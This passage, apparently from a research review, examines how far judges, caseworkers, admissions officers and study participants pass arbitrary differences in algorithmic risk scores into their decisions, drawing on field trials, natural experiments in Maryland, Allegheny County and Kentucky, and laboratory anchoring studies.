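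Lee and colleagues also considered whether a floor effect could explain the small average effect. The two scores disagreed most often in the middle of the scale, where officers reject nearly everyone, so most of these applicants may have had no chance under either score. The researchers therefore analysed separately 3,561 applicants whose two scores differed and included at least one 9 or 10. Officers admitted about 9% of this group when they saw the lower score. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 points and two significant results in opposite directions. Correcting the signs changes the average to about +0.5 points and makes both significant results positive. The corrected average is still well within the range of chance, with an interval from roughly −1.4 to +2.4 points.

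### How much the null result excludes

The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. This excludes an effect as large as one would expect if officers simply followed the score, and Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that officers' sensitivity to the score was not large. But officers admitted only about 4% of applicants in the disagreement group when they saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

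The main estimate implies that about 60 of the 14,305 decisions depended on which score the officer saw, after opposite reactions cancel out. The top of the interval implies about 150, compared with roughly 570 admissions if officers had seen every applicant's lower score. An experiment would need about 95,000 applications, nearly five times as many as this university received, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 points.

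Lee and colleagues found no significant effect in any demographic group, but the estimates for particular groups are less precise. For applicants from underrepresented minorities, the estimate is +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, so a sizeable increase of 4 points remains possible.

The experiment also measured the effect of displaying a score, whether or not the officer paid attention to it. If officers consulted the score for only half of the applications, the effect on those decisions would be twice the average. A third group of applications with no score would have helped distinguish officers who ignore the score from officers who sensibly discount it, because the latter should still make some decisions differently than they would without a score.

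An officer who responded to the score would not necessarily be passing on the effects of chance alone, since the models may disagree partly because of real differences between the two years. Lee and colleagues suggest training several models on random subsets of the same records to isolate the effect of sampling. They leave open whether officers would respond similarly to models that differ in type, settings or the facts they use.

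### Where the three conditions come from

In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Lee and colleagues suggested that officers' expertise, strong institutional norms and accountability had probably made them less sensitive to the score. They warned that arbitrariness might have larger effects in settings with less expertise, weaker accountability or decisions tied more closely to predictions. The second version also contains this conjecture.

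Lee and colleagues are more guarded in the later conference version, where they say their design cannot identify which features of the admissions process were responsible for the result, or whether it would hold without them. The officers had expertise and discretion, they had essays and letters to read, and they saw a coarse score instead of a recommendation. Any of these could explain the result.

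The wording of the accountability condition also changed. The first version refers to weaker accountability, and the later one to institutional pressure that rewards mechanical compliance with the algorithm. Under that pressure, reviewers are strongly accountable, but for compliance. A test of the conjecture would therefore have to vary accountability for compliance separately from accountability for the quality of judgment.

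### Trials that vary whether reviewers have a tool

Other randomised field trials give reviewers the tool in some cases and withhold it in others. Their average effects are weak evidence of how sensitive reviewers are to the score. Suppose a judge releases 60% of defendants when she sees no risk score, 70% when she sees a low-risk score and 50% when she sees a high-risk score. If the two scores are equally common and assigned at random, she releases 60% of defendants with or without the tool, but switching a defendant's score from high-risk to low-risk raises his chance of release by 20 percentage points.

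Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation about bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd.

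In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the judge ordered 705 signature bonds (promises to return to court that require no deposit) in each group, or 74.4% of cases with the printout and 74.8% without it. The printout may still have had opposite effects on women and men. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the printout and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues regard the evidence for such differences as only suggestive, but they think the tool may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

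A follow-up to the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), develops a way to assess whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions and how the formula would have performed alone, although the experiment had no group in which the formula made the decisions. Both analyses assess the value of having the tool. Because every defendant's scores came from one fixed formula, neither can show what the judge would have done if an equally good formula had produced a different score.

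Researchers can learn more from this type of trial about how sensitive reviewers are to the score if they calculate it for every case, including those where reviewers cannot see it. They can then compare how steeply the rate at which reviewers act rises with the score when it is visible and when it is hidden. If seeing a high score pushes reviewers to act, the slope should be steeper when the score is visible.

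Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, make this comparison for child protection in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and usually had only minutes for each. For a random set of households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial included 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

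Investigation rates were nearly flat across the range of scores, whether or not teams could see them. Teams with the tool did not investigate more families overall. But children whose cases were reviewed with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills argue that the tool saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current report and on what had changed at home.

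The trial therefore shows that a tool can change what reviewers do even if they do not act more often on higher scores. The admissions officers may have used their scores in a similar way, but their experiment cannot test this. In Colorado, a different but equally accurate score might have had little effect on the average decision, because teams did not treat the score as an instruction.

A flat average can still hide sensitivity to the score in particular groups. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with such scores. With the tool, the two rates were similar. Grimon and Mills suggest that the low scores may have corrected workers' assumptions about these families. If so, an arbitrary change from a low score to a high one could have taken that protection away from a Black child. This evidence is fragile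 because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

The Colorado teams also worked under conditions much like those in admissions. They knew the details of the current report, which the algorithm did not use. Their training included cases where following the score would have been wrong, and they faced no professional penalty for not reading it. Grimon and Mills estimated what would happen if investigations were compulsory above a certain score. They concluded that the teams' own decisions with the tool were probably more effective and more equitable than such a rule would be. This was a statistical projection, because no families in the trial were subject to the rule.

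*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) provides more detail about what experts may know that an algorithm does not. It studies a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 students to an intensive advising programme and 517 to standard advising. The programme combined algorithmic alerts with regular reviews of students' degree plans and targeted help from advisers. It raised graduation rates after six years, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the other two parts.

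Schechtman and colleagues then looked for expertise within the programme group, where nothing further was randomised. They compared students with similar administrative records and tested whether those who received a particular kind of help later had different results from those who did not. A difference means the help changed results, advisers chose whom to help using information the algorithm lacked, or both. They found a difference for five kinds of help, and from this they estimate that advisers plausibly used such information in about two-thirds of their interventions.

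They also prove that such data cannot establish expertise without further evidence, so they read the advisers' notes, which often mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. In an example based on a real case, a student's medical condition prevented long walks, so an adviser arranged a timetable with nearby classrooms, which no model trained on grades and enrolment records could have recommended.

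In the theoretical models, knowledge of this sort makes it sensible to give the score little weight. But Schechtman and colleagues did not have the historical risk scores or the details of the model, so they could not test whether advisers gave the score little weight. An adviser may know a lot about a student and still use the alert to decide whom to call first.

### What happens after repeated use

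All of these trials measured reviewers over a limited period, and a person's response to a tool can change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took this into account. They divide the effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

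total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes to someone using it for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference made by having used it in every earlier case. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares the unassisted decisions of people who have just lost the tool with those of people who never had it. A negative skilling effect on decision quality would mean that using the tool had eroded reviewers' own ability. In the weighting formula, their expertise would be lower, so they would be less able to absorb an arbitrary score.

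Many trials, including the one in Dane County, decide case by case whether the reviewer sees the tool. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a misleading estimate of what will happen when the tool is always on. In one of their models, a reviewer's chance of agreeing with the algorithm is

q₀ + β_Z + β_S × S

when she sees its recommendation, and q₀ when she does not. S is a running average of her past exposure, from 0 for someone who has never seen the tool to 1 for someone who always has. Suppose q₀ is 60%, β_Z is 10 points and β_S is 20 points. In a long trial that shows the tool in half of cases, S settles around 0.5. The reviewer then agrees with the algorithm 80% of the time when she sees its recommendation, 20 points more than when she does not. Once the tool is always on, S approaches 1 and agreement rises to 90%, so the trial has understated the effect by a third. If reviewers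 instead grow tired of alerts and start to disregard them, the trial overstates the tool's influence.

The Dane County researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of an effect, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have lacked the power to detect one. In Colorado, the same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without the tool. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm during the first three quarters of the trial and none in the last, possibly because there was little time left to observe hospital visits. They argue that any learning would make their estimates conservative, since workers would also apply better habits to families without scores. This argument is reasonable for learning, but it does not cover workers who would come to rely too heavily on the tool, or stop noticing it, if they saw it every day.

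The admissions experiment largely avoids this bias. Officers saw a score for every application, and the lottery changed only which score they saw, so the experiment did not limit their exposure to the tool. But it covered only one admissions season. Officers who have seen several years of sensible scores might check them less closely, and the same lottery could then produce a larger effect. Or they might learn that the scores miss what they care about and ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi's framework doesn't show which is more likely, and it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial. An institution that retrains its model every year changes the scores and the reviewers' experience of them at the same time.

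To measure the effects of practice, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it on staggered dates. Even a simple version needs at least two reviewers for each time period, so the design requires many people, and its estimates are less precise than those from a case-by-case lottery. A large admissions office could combine it with the lottery that Lee and colleagues used, by randomly choosing between two models' scores for every officer who currently has the tool. Comparing new and long-standing users would show whether sensitivity to the score grows with practice, and comparing users with officers who lack the tool would show whether users were using the score at all.

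## Natural experiments with accidental errors and new recommendations

Few institutions let researchers randomly assign the scores their staff see, but mistakes can have a similar effect. If a clerk copies the wrong number, or a database returns a zero where it should return a three, the reviewer sees different scores for two similar people. Comparing their outcomes shows how much of the difference in scores carried through to the reviewer's decisions. This works only if the mistake is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision, which researchers have to check because the scores were not randomly assigned.

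A clerical error is arbitrary variation, but a careful reviewer could find the correct value. When two equally accurate models disagree, the file may contain no error to correct. Reviewers might therefore keep a miscopied number from affecting the final decision and still let that decision depend on which model was used.

### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Maryland's sentencing guidelines give circuit court judges a recommended range for each sentence. A prosecutor or a parole and probation agent usually fills in a worksheet with points for the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, then looks up the range in a grid. The calculation is done on paper, but like an algorithm it turns facts about a person into a recommended action. The guidelines are advisory, and judges need not give written reasons for departing from them. Fewer than half of sentences fall within the range.

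Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, recalculated the ranges for 17,052 men aged 18 to 35 whom these courts sentenced on a single count between 2001 and 2004. Interns checked suspicious cases against the original worksheets to exclude typing mistakes made after sentencing. About 10% of the recommendations (1,714) were wrong. In 1,588 of these cases, the person filling in the worksheet had copied the wrong range from the grid. The other errors came from looking up the wrong seriousness score or adding incorrectly.

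The errors were large compared with the average correct recommendation, which was 45 months measured at the middle of the range. Recommendations that were too low were off by 18 months on average, and those that were too high by 27 months. The median errors were smaller, at 11 and 12 months respectively.

Bushway and colleagues then estimated how sentences responded to each part of the recommendation:

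sentence = a × correct months + h × months added in error − l × months left out in error + other factors.

The coefficient a does not measure the worksheet's influence on judges. Judges and legislators probably agree that some crimes deserve longer sentences than others, so sentences would rise with the correct recommendation even if no judge read the worksheet. Months added or left out by mistake do not reflect that agreement, so h and l would both be zero if judges ignored the worksheet or corrected it.

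| Effect on the sentence, in days | Drug | Violent | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct month | +11.8 | +21.5 | +13.0 |
| Each month added in error | +6.1 | +12.6 | +0.5 |
| Each month left out in error | −6.7 | −21.7 | −2.1 |
| Number of cases | 9,983 | 4,630 | 2,439 |

In drug cases, the sentence changed by roughly a fifth of each error in the recommendation. In violent cases, it changed by about two-fifths of the error when the recommendation was too high and seven-tenths when it was too low. Recommendations that were too low in violent cases were off by an average of 22 months, which by these estimates took about 16 months off the sentence. In property cases, neither kind of error had an effect distinguishable from zero.

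Algorithmic sensitivity concerns yes-or-no decisions, and the closest equivalent here is whether the offender was locked up at all. In violent cases, a ten-month error in either direction changed the chance of being locked up by about 4 percentage points. In drug cases, ten added months raised that chance by about 2 percentage points, but omitted months had no clear effect.

In their summary, Bushway and colleagues say that a typical low error, which made the recommendation 18 months too short, cut the sentence by nearly 8 months, while a typical high error of 27 months added about 4. Their separate estimates for the three offence types, weighted by the number and size of the errors, imply more even effects, with a cut of about 5 months and an increase of about 5½. The claim that judges follow lenient errors more readily therefore depends on violent cases, and even there the asymmetry disappears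 among defendants who pleaded guilty.

Some of the errors may also have been deliberate in cases that ended in guilty pleas. Prosecutors and defence lawyers use the worksheets when they bargain, so they might have agreed on a sentence first and then entered a range that made it look normal. The range would then seem to have caused the sentence. Pleas were in fact more common when the recommendation was too high (80% of cases) than when it was correct (71%).

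Two findings count against this explanation. First, errors were more common for unfamiliar offences and, in drug cases, among lawyers who rarely filled in worksheets, as one would expect of honest mistakes. Second, if lawyers had fitted the range to an agreed sentence, sentences should have followed wrong ranges as closely as correct ones, but in drug cases they followed wrong ranges about half as closely. In violent cases, judges did follow recommendations that were mistakenly low as closely as correct ones, but this effect was weaker among guilty pleas, where a hidden deal should have made it stronger.

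Even an accidental error can affect a sentence through plea bargaining. A defendant who sees a high recommended sentencing range may accept a worse deal, and the judge may then simply approve it. The estimates therefore measure how much arbitrariness the whole court process, including the lawyers, passed on to sentences, and the judge's own share could be smaller.

### Is expertise the reason property cases differ?

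The property cases are the closest field evidence on expertise, because the same courts used the same kind of worksheet under the same rules. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges knew these cases best. Circuit judges have often served in lower courts, which handle many property crimes, so they may already have had a firm idea of the right sentence. In the weighting formula, this corresponds to giving the worksheet a w close to zero.

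However, this null result is less precise than it looks, as it rests on 85 property cases with high errors and 167 with low ones. For each month added in error, the 95% interval for the change in sentence is about −2 to +3 days, which excludes an effect as large as the one in drug cases. For months left out, the interval runs from about 14 days shorter to about 10 days longer, so judges may have followed low errors in property cases as much as in drug cases, or more.

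Drug cases are also hard to reconcile with the expertise account. They made up about 60% of these convictions, and the average drug case had 297 similar convictions in the same jurisdiction and year, compared with 13 for violent offences and 10 for property offences. If handling similar cases in their current work protected judges against errors, drug sentences should have moved least. The expertise account therefore depends on what judges had learned earlier in the lower courts. The data did not identify the judges, so nobody could check whether those with more lower-court experience passed on less of the error.

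Bushway and colleagues tested whether errors mattered less for offences that a court had seen more often that year, with mixed results. For violent offences, months mistakenly left out of the recommendation shortened sentences by more when the court had seen the offence more often, the opposite of what we would expect if expertise made errors matter less.

Property and violent cases differ in other ways. The violent-crime worksheet has an extra scoring step and a grid of 120 cells, compared with 48 for property crime, so errors are harder to notice. The stakes are also higher, with an average sentence of 959 days, compared with 440 for property crime. A judge may rely on the worksheet in a violent case because she is less sure of the right sentence, because she can't easily check the arithmetic, or because she fears criticism. Three offence types are too few to separate these explanations,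 so the Maryland results are consistent with the expertise condition but don't establish it.

The results show that a court can pass on arbitrary variation even when following the recommendation is entirely optional. Requiring reasons or approval for an override may make this worse, but the recommendations influenced these judges without either requirement.

### Parole boards as a second check

An error that the judge doesn't catch may still have little effect on how long someone spends in prison. Maryland's parole boards can see the original worksheet, but they also know how the prisoner has behaved since sentencing. Bushway and colleagues had data on time served for 8,184 of the sentences, mostly the more serious ones.

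In violent cases, a month added in error lengthened time served by 0.1 days, and a month left out in error shortened it by 1.3 days. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero, although the same kinds of error had changed sentences in this group by 17 and 20 days. Among prisoners with equally long sentences, each month of error seemed to shift time served by about 3 days in the opposite direction, as if the boards were compensating. The researchers treat this finding as tentative because it could be due to chance.

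The evidence that boards absorbed errors is stronger for months added than for months left out. In violent cases, each correct month increased time served by about 5 days, significantly more than each month added in error, even though the two had affected sentences almost equally. The estimate for months left out is too imprecise to support a similar conclusion. In drug cases the boards absorbed less, and each month added in error still increased time served by about 3 days.

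A second reviewer may help because she has evidence the first one lacked. In Maryland, that evidence came from observing the prisoner for months or years. A second reader of a loan application or school essay would not have evidence of that kind.

### A technical fault in child-protection scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the child-abuse hotline workers who decide which reports the county should investigate. Two models predict whether each child will be removed from home and whether someone will report the family again. The tool converts these predictions to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also adds a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. The decision is therefore tied more closely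 to the score at or above that cut-off than below it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in the live system. Database queries sometimes returned zero for facts about a family when the true value was not zero. The county later recalculated the scores from corrected data. Some of the differences came from ordinary changes to records as a case develops rather than the fault, for example when investigators identify a different person as the perpetrator.

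Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published more detailed counts in their follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which examined 10,946 reports from the tool's first seventeen months. The displayed score was too low in 5,836 of them, too high in 2,652 and correct in 2,458, although most of the errors were small. The mandatory flag was missing from 1,958 reports that should have had it and appeared by mistake on only 41.

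Workers had spoken to the caller and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts. Many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. They could not see which facts had gone into the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this could have helped or hindered them. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers who saw it might also have decided they did not need to open the records.

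In the first analysis, workers sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. This is weak evidence that workers adhere less to mistaken flags, because such flags were rare. If the 57% is based on about 41 reports, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%.

The evidence is better that workers noticed danger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

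These figures show that workers did not follow the score automatically, but not how much it influenced them. Measuring that influence requires comparing families with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Fogliato and colleagues did this and found that workers investigated families more often when the displayed score was too low. A falsely low score is unlikely to have made workers more worried, so these families probably differed in some other way. The researchers could also predict the errors from facts about the case better than chance. Unlike the copying slips in Maryland, these errors were not random, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of errors affected the decision.

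The tool did change decisions overall. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, the share that workers investigated rose from 65% before the tool to 77% afterwards. Among all other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%. Yet most reports in the first group never displayed their flag, and workers investigated them about as often as those that did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most displayed scores were still fairly high, and that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history. The Colorado trial also suggested that a tool can redirect reviewers' attention without determining their decisions.

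Mistaken flags may have had a stronger effect than mistaken scores. In the follow-up's statistical model, a mistaken flag on a report with an inflated score more than doubled the odds of an investigation. That would raise a family's chance of being investigated from 50% to about 71%, for example. The result had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01. Investigated families with mistaken flags also seemed less likely to need services than similar families.

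The two analyses are compatible. Workers may have rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated more of the mistakenly flagged families than they would have without a flag. If so, the tighter coupling passed on some errors that workers would otherwise have absorbed. It may also have changed which decisions workers were accountable for, because they needed permission to drop a flagged report but not to investigate it.

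### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

In June 2011, Kentucky changed the advice attached to a risk score without changing how the score was calculated. The new advice was a deliberate policy, not arbitrary variation, but it shows what happens when a state ties a score more closely to a decision.

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court employee called a pretrial officer scores the person on a checklist from 0 to 24, mostly using their criminal record, to predict whether they will miss court or be arrested again. Within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail, the officer phones a judge, who sets bail in a few minutes. The judge hears only the risk level, which is low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. The new law recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for people at low or moderate risk and gave no recommendation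 for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the scoring method stayed the same. She used two strategies to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

The first, called differences-in-differences, compares how bail decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. If something else had made judges more lenient towards everyone, decisions for high-risk defendants would have changed too. Relative to that group, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. It rose at every score from 0 to 13.

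The second strategy compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law changed, those just below it received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above. The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap, because the risk level also changes at the cut-off and people just above it are more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants who scored 14.

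One difficulty remains. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers had previously been free to leave out of the conversation. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often they had heard it before, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If hearing the level has the same effect in both periods, judges had already heard it in about 7.9 / 9.9, or 80%, of cases. The effect of the recommendation, in percentage points, is then

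6.2 − 0.2 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high".

Given the earlier gap of 6.5 points, that last effect is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the cut-off. These limits treat each estimate as exact, but the data from before the law cover less than three months, so the real uncertainty is greater.

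Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist. Judges would have known that they were low-risk without hearing the level. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%, which suggests that judges were responding to more than new information about risk.

When a score comes from a checklist, people with neighbouring scores may differ in important ways, so comparing those on either side of a cut-off can mislead. Fogliato and colleagues decided against this method in Allegheny County for that reason. In Kentucky, for example, felony convictions jump at the cut-off. Albright's subtraction removes any such difference that stayed the same after the law, so her main estimate is better protected than a simple comparison would be.

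### What the Kentucky cut-offs imply for arbitrary scores

The boundary between low and moderate risk is closer to the problem of arbitrary variation than the recommendation is. After the law, defendants with 5 points and those with 6 both had a recommendation for lenient bail, and the judge did not see their points. Yet the estimated chance of lenient bail was about 10 percentage points lower at 6 points than at 5. If the objection about neighbouring scores accounts for little of this gap, an error that moved someone from 5 points to 6 would have deprived them of lenient bail about one time in ten. An equally accurate checklist that gave one fact a slightly different weight could have had the same effect.

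Grouping scores into levels removes arbitrary variation away from the boundaries, because a judge who is told only "moderate" can't respond to the difference between 8 points and 9.

The recommendation's cut-off was also a choice. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32% had been receiving lenient bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have recommended lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14. A defendant with 8 points would not have received that recommendation under the lower cut-off, although the prediction about him would have been the same. Kentucky chose the higher cut-off because it wanted to reduce the number of people in jail. When an institution sets a cut-off without such a reason, the recommendation can be arbitrary even if the prediction is sound.

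The estimates imply that about 46% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail after the law, so judges still rejected the new recommendation in roughly half of these cases. The recommendation also did not benefit all defendants equally. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright, in earlier work on Kentucky, found that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

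### Blame and other explanations

Albright explains the increase in lenient bail by the blame judges expect for visible mistakes, since a bad release is easy to see and a needless detention is not. In Albright's model, a judge chooses lenient bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it ≤ chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detaining someone.

Suppose half of the people who must pay bail stay in jail, and a judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 1 unit and being blamed for a bad release as a loss of 2. She will choose lenient bail if the chance of misconduct is at most 25%. If a recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, reducing her loss from a bad release to 1.25 units, she will accept a chance of up to 40%, even though her estimate of the risk has not changed. Albright reduces the loss from mistakes that follow a recommendation,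 whereas McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar result by increasing the loss from mistakes that go against one.

The model also predicts that bail decisions would hardly have changed if recommendations only informed judges, since judges already knew the risk levels in most cases. The data contradict this prediction. Albright adds some anecdotal support for the role of blame. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a school therapist described how hard it would be to let someone go after a tool had rated them high-risk. She also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

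But none of the Kentucky data measure blame, and several other explanations would produce the same increase. Judges may have taken the law as the state's view of normal risk and revised their own standards. Some may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. Others may have wanted to avoid even the small effort of giving a reason, or may have treated the recommendation as the default. Albright is more cautious in the abstract published with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, attributing the results to a change in the cost of certain decisions without mentioning liability.

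The two explanations have different implications for arbitrary variation. A judge who wants protection from blame has a reason to follow any official recommendation, even one based on an accidental error, because following it protects her whether or not it is right. A judge who has adopted the state's standard would apply it to her own view of the defendant and could still reject a recommendation that looked wrong. Comparing judges who face an election soon with other judges might help distinguish the explanations, since blame should matter more to the first group.

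Evidence from immigration detention is consistent with the Kentucky evidence but harder to interpret. Albright reports that David Hausman (2024) studied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose risk tool stopped recommending release. Release rates fell by half. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been responding to the missing recommendations, the new predictions or both.

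Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk assessment at sentencing in Virginia. Fogliato and colleagues cite this study among evaluations of systems in use, which rarely found the large falls in incarceration that advocates had expected. One explanation they draw from it is that judges vary widely in how far they follow the tools, a difference that an average response can conceal. Where judges differ this way, the effect of an arbitrary score depends partly on which judge hears the case, so the defendant is subject to both the algorithm's arbitrariness and inconsistency between judges.

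The table compares the main results. The figures in the third column measure different outcomes, so their sizes cannot be ranked against one another.

| Setting | Source of variation | Share passed on | Condition tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, drug sentences | Worksheet errors | About 20% of each error | Expertise, mixed with complexity and stakes |
| Maryland, violent sentences | Worksheet errors | About 40% of high errors and 70% of low ones | Expertise, mixed with complexity and stakes |
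| Maryland, property sentences | Worksheet errors | None detected, but imprecise for low errors | Expertise, mixed with complexity and stakes |
| Allegheny County hotline | Faulty database queries | Not measurable; workers investigated 57% of reports with mistaken flags and 66% of all flagged reports | Coupling, through the mandatory flag; no clean test |
| Kentucky bail, low–moderate boundary | One point on a checklist | About 10 percentage points, if neighbouring defendants are alike | Coupling, through risk levels |
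| Kentucky bail, moderate–high boundary | New recommendation for lenient bail | 4.6–6.2 percentage points | Coupling, and possibly accountability |
| US immigration detention | Removal of release recommendations, with new predictions | Release rates fell by half; separate effects unknown | Coupling, mixed with changed predictions |

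## Laboratory experiments on expertise, accountability and time pressure

In a laboratory, researchers can show two people the same file with different scores, or deliberately attach wrong advice. No real defendant or patient is harmed, so the scores can differ by much more than any university would allow in its admissions. But the reviewers know that nothing depends on their decisions, and most experimenters plant errors instead of comparing two defensible scores.

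### When the displayed score changes

A two-part online experiment on recidivism came close to measuring sensitivity directly. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They rated each person's risk of reoffending and predicted whether that person would commit a new crime within two years. The first part had three groups of 75 participants. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw each person's score from COMPAS, a risk tool used in many US courts, and the third saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias. Their predictions were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, respectively, differences that chance could explain. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

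The score did influence participants, although those results might suggest that they ignored it. In the second part, the researchers gave one group the COMPAS score minus three points and another group the score plus three, keeping both within a scale of 0 to 10. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave the 40 defendants an average rating of 3.88, while those who saw the raised scores gave the same defendants 5.96. This is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. The comparison between having a score and having none had not shown how strongly a score could influence people, and the same was true of the field trials that gave reviewers a tool in some cases and withheld it in others.

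The two displayed scores differed by six points in the middle of the scale and by as few as three at the top, so the ratings differed by at least a third as much as the scores. The published estimate of this share is 57%, which is hard to reconcile with the averages unless most of the defendants had scores at the ends of the scale. The published results don't include the number of yes-or-no predictions that changed, which algorithmic sensitivity measures. A six-point gap is also far larger than the typical disagreement between the two admissions models, which was about one and a half deciles.

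People can anchor on a number that has nothing to do with the case. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked legal professionals to roll a pair of rigged dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number. The experiment didn't involve a model, but it shows that people with legal training can let arbitrary variation affect their decisions.

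### How much weight people give a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how much weight people give to a score they can compare with a file. They trained a model on records of felony defendants to predict who would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Then 554 Mechanical Turk workers each estimated this risk for 25 defendants, some with the model's prediction and some without. Accurate estimates earned them a larger bonus. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated

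influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it).

An influence of 0 means that participants ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. If people average the score with their own reading, influence equals w in the weighting formula. Average influence was 0.61. If people respond to a change of model as they did to this score, a second model that scored a defendant's risk 10 points higher would raise the average estimate by about 6 points.

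Judged by accuracy, 0.61 was too low. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants scored 0.756 without the model's predictions and 0.786 with them, while the model alone scored 0.807. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy, the ten who copied the model's predictions did best. But copying would also have carried into their decisions every arbitrary difference between that model and equally good alternatives.

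Participants couldn't tell how much weight to give the score. By chance, the model was much more accurate on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it did on the set they saw. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions were, on average, less accurate. In the theoretical example, an expert keeps an arbitrary score out of her decisions only if she knows she is an expert, and these participants had little idea how good their own predictions were.

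The weight participants gave the model's prediction also depended on the defendant's race. When the prediction was higher than the estimate participants made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (p = 0.02). The difference in how much the prediction raised estimated risk was less certain (p = 0.08). If it is real, arbitrary variation with no racial pattern could still harm Black defendants more, because reviewers would accept more of each upward error.

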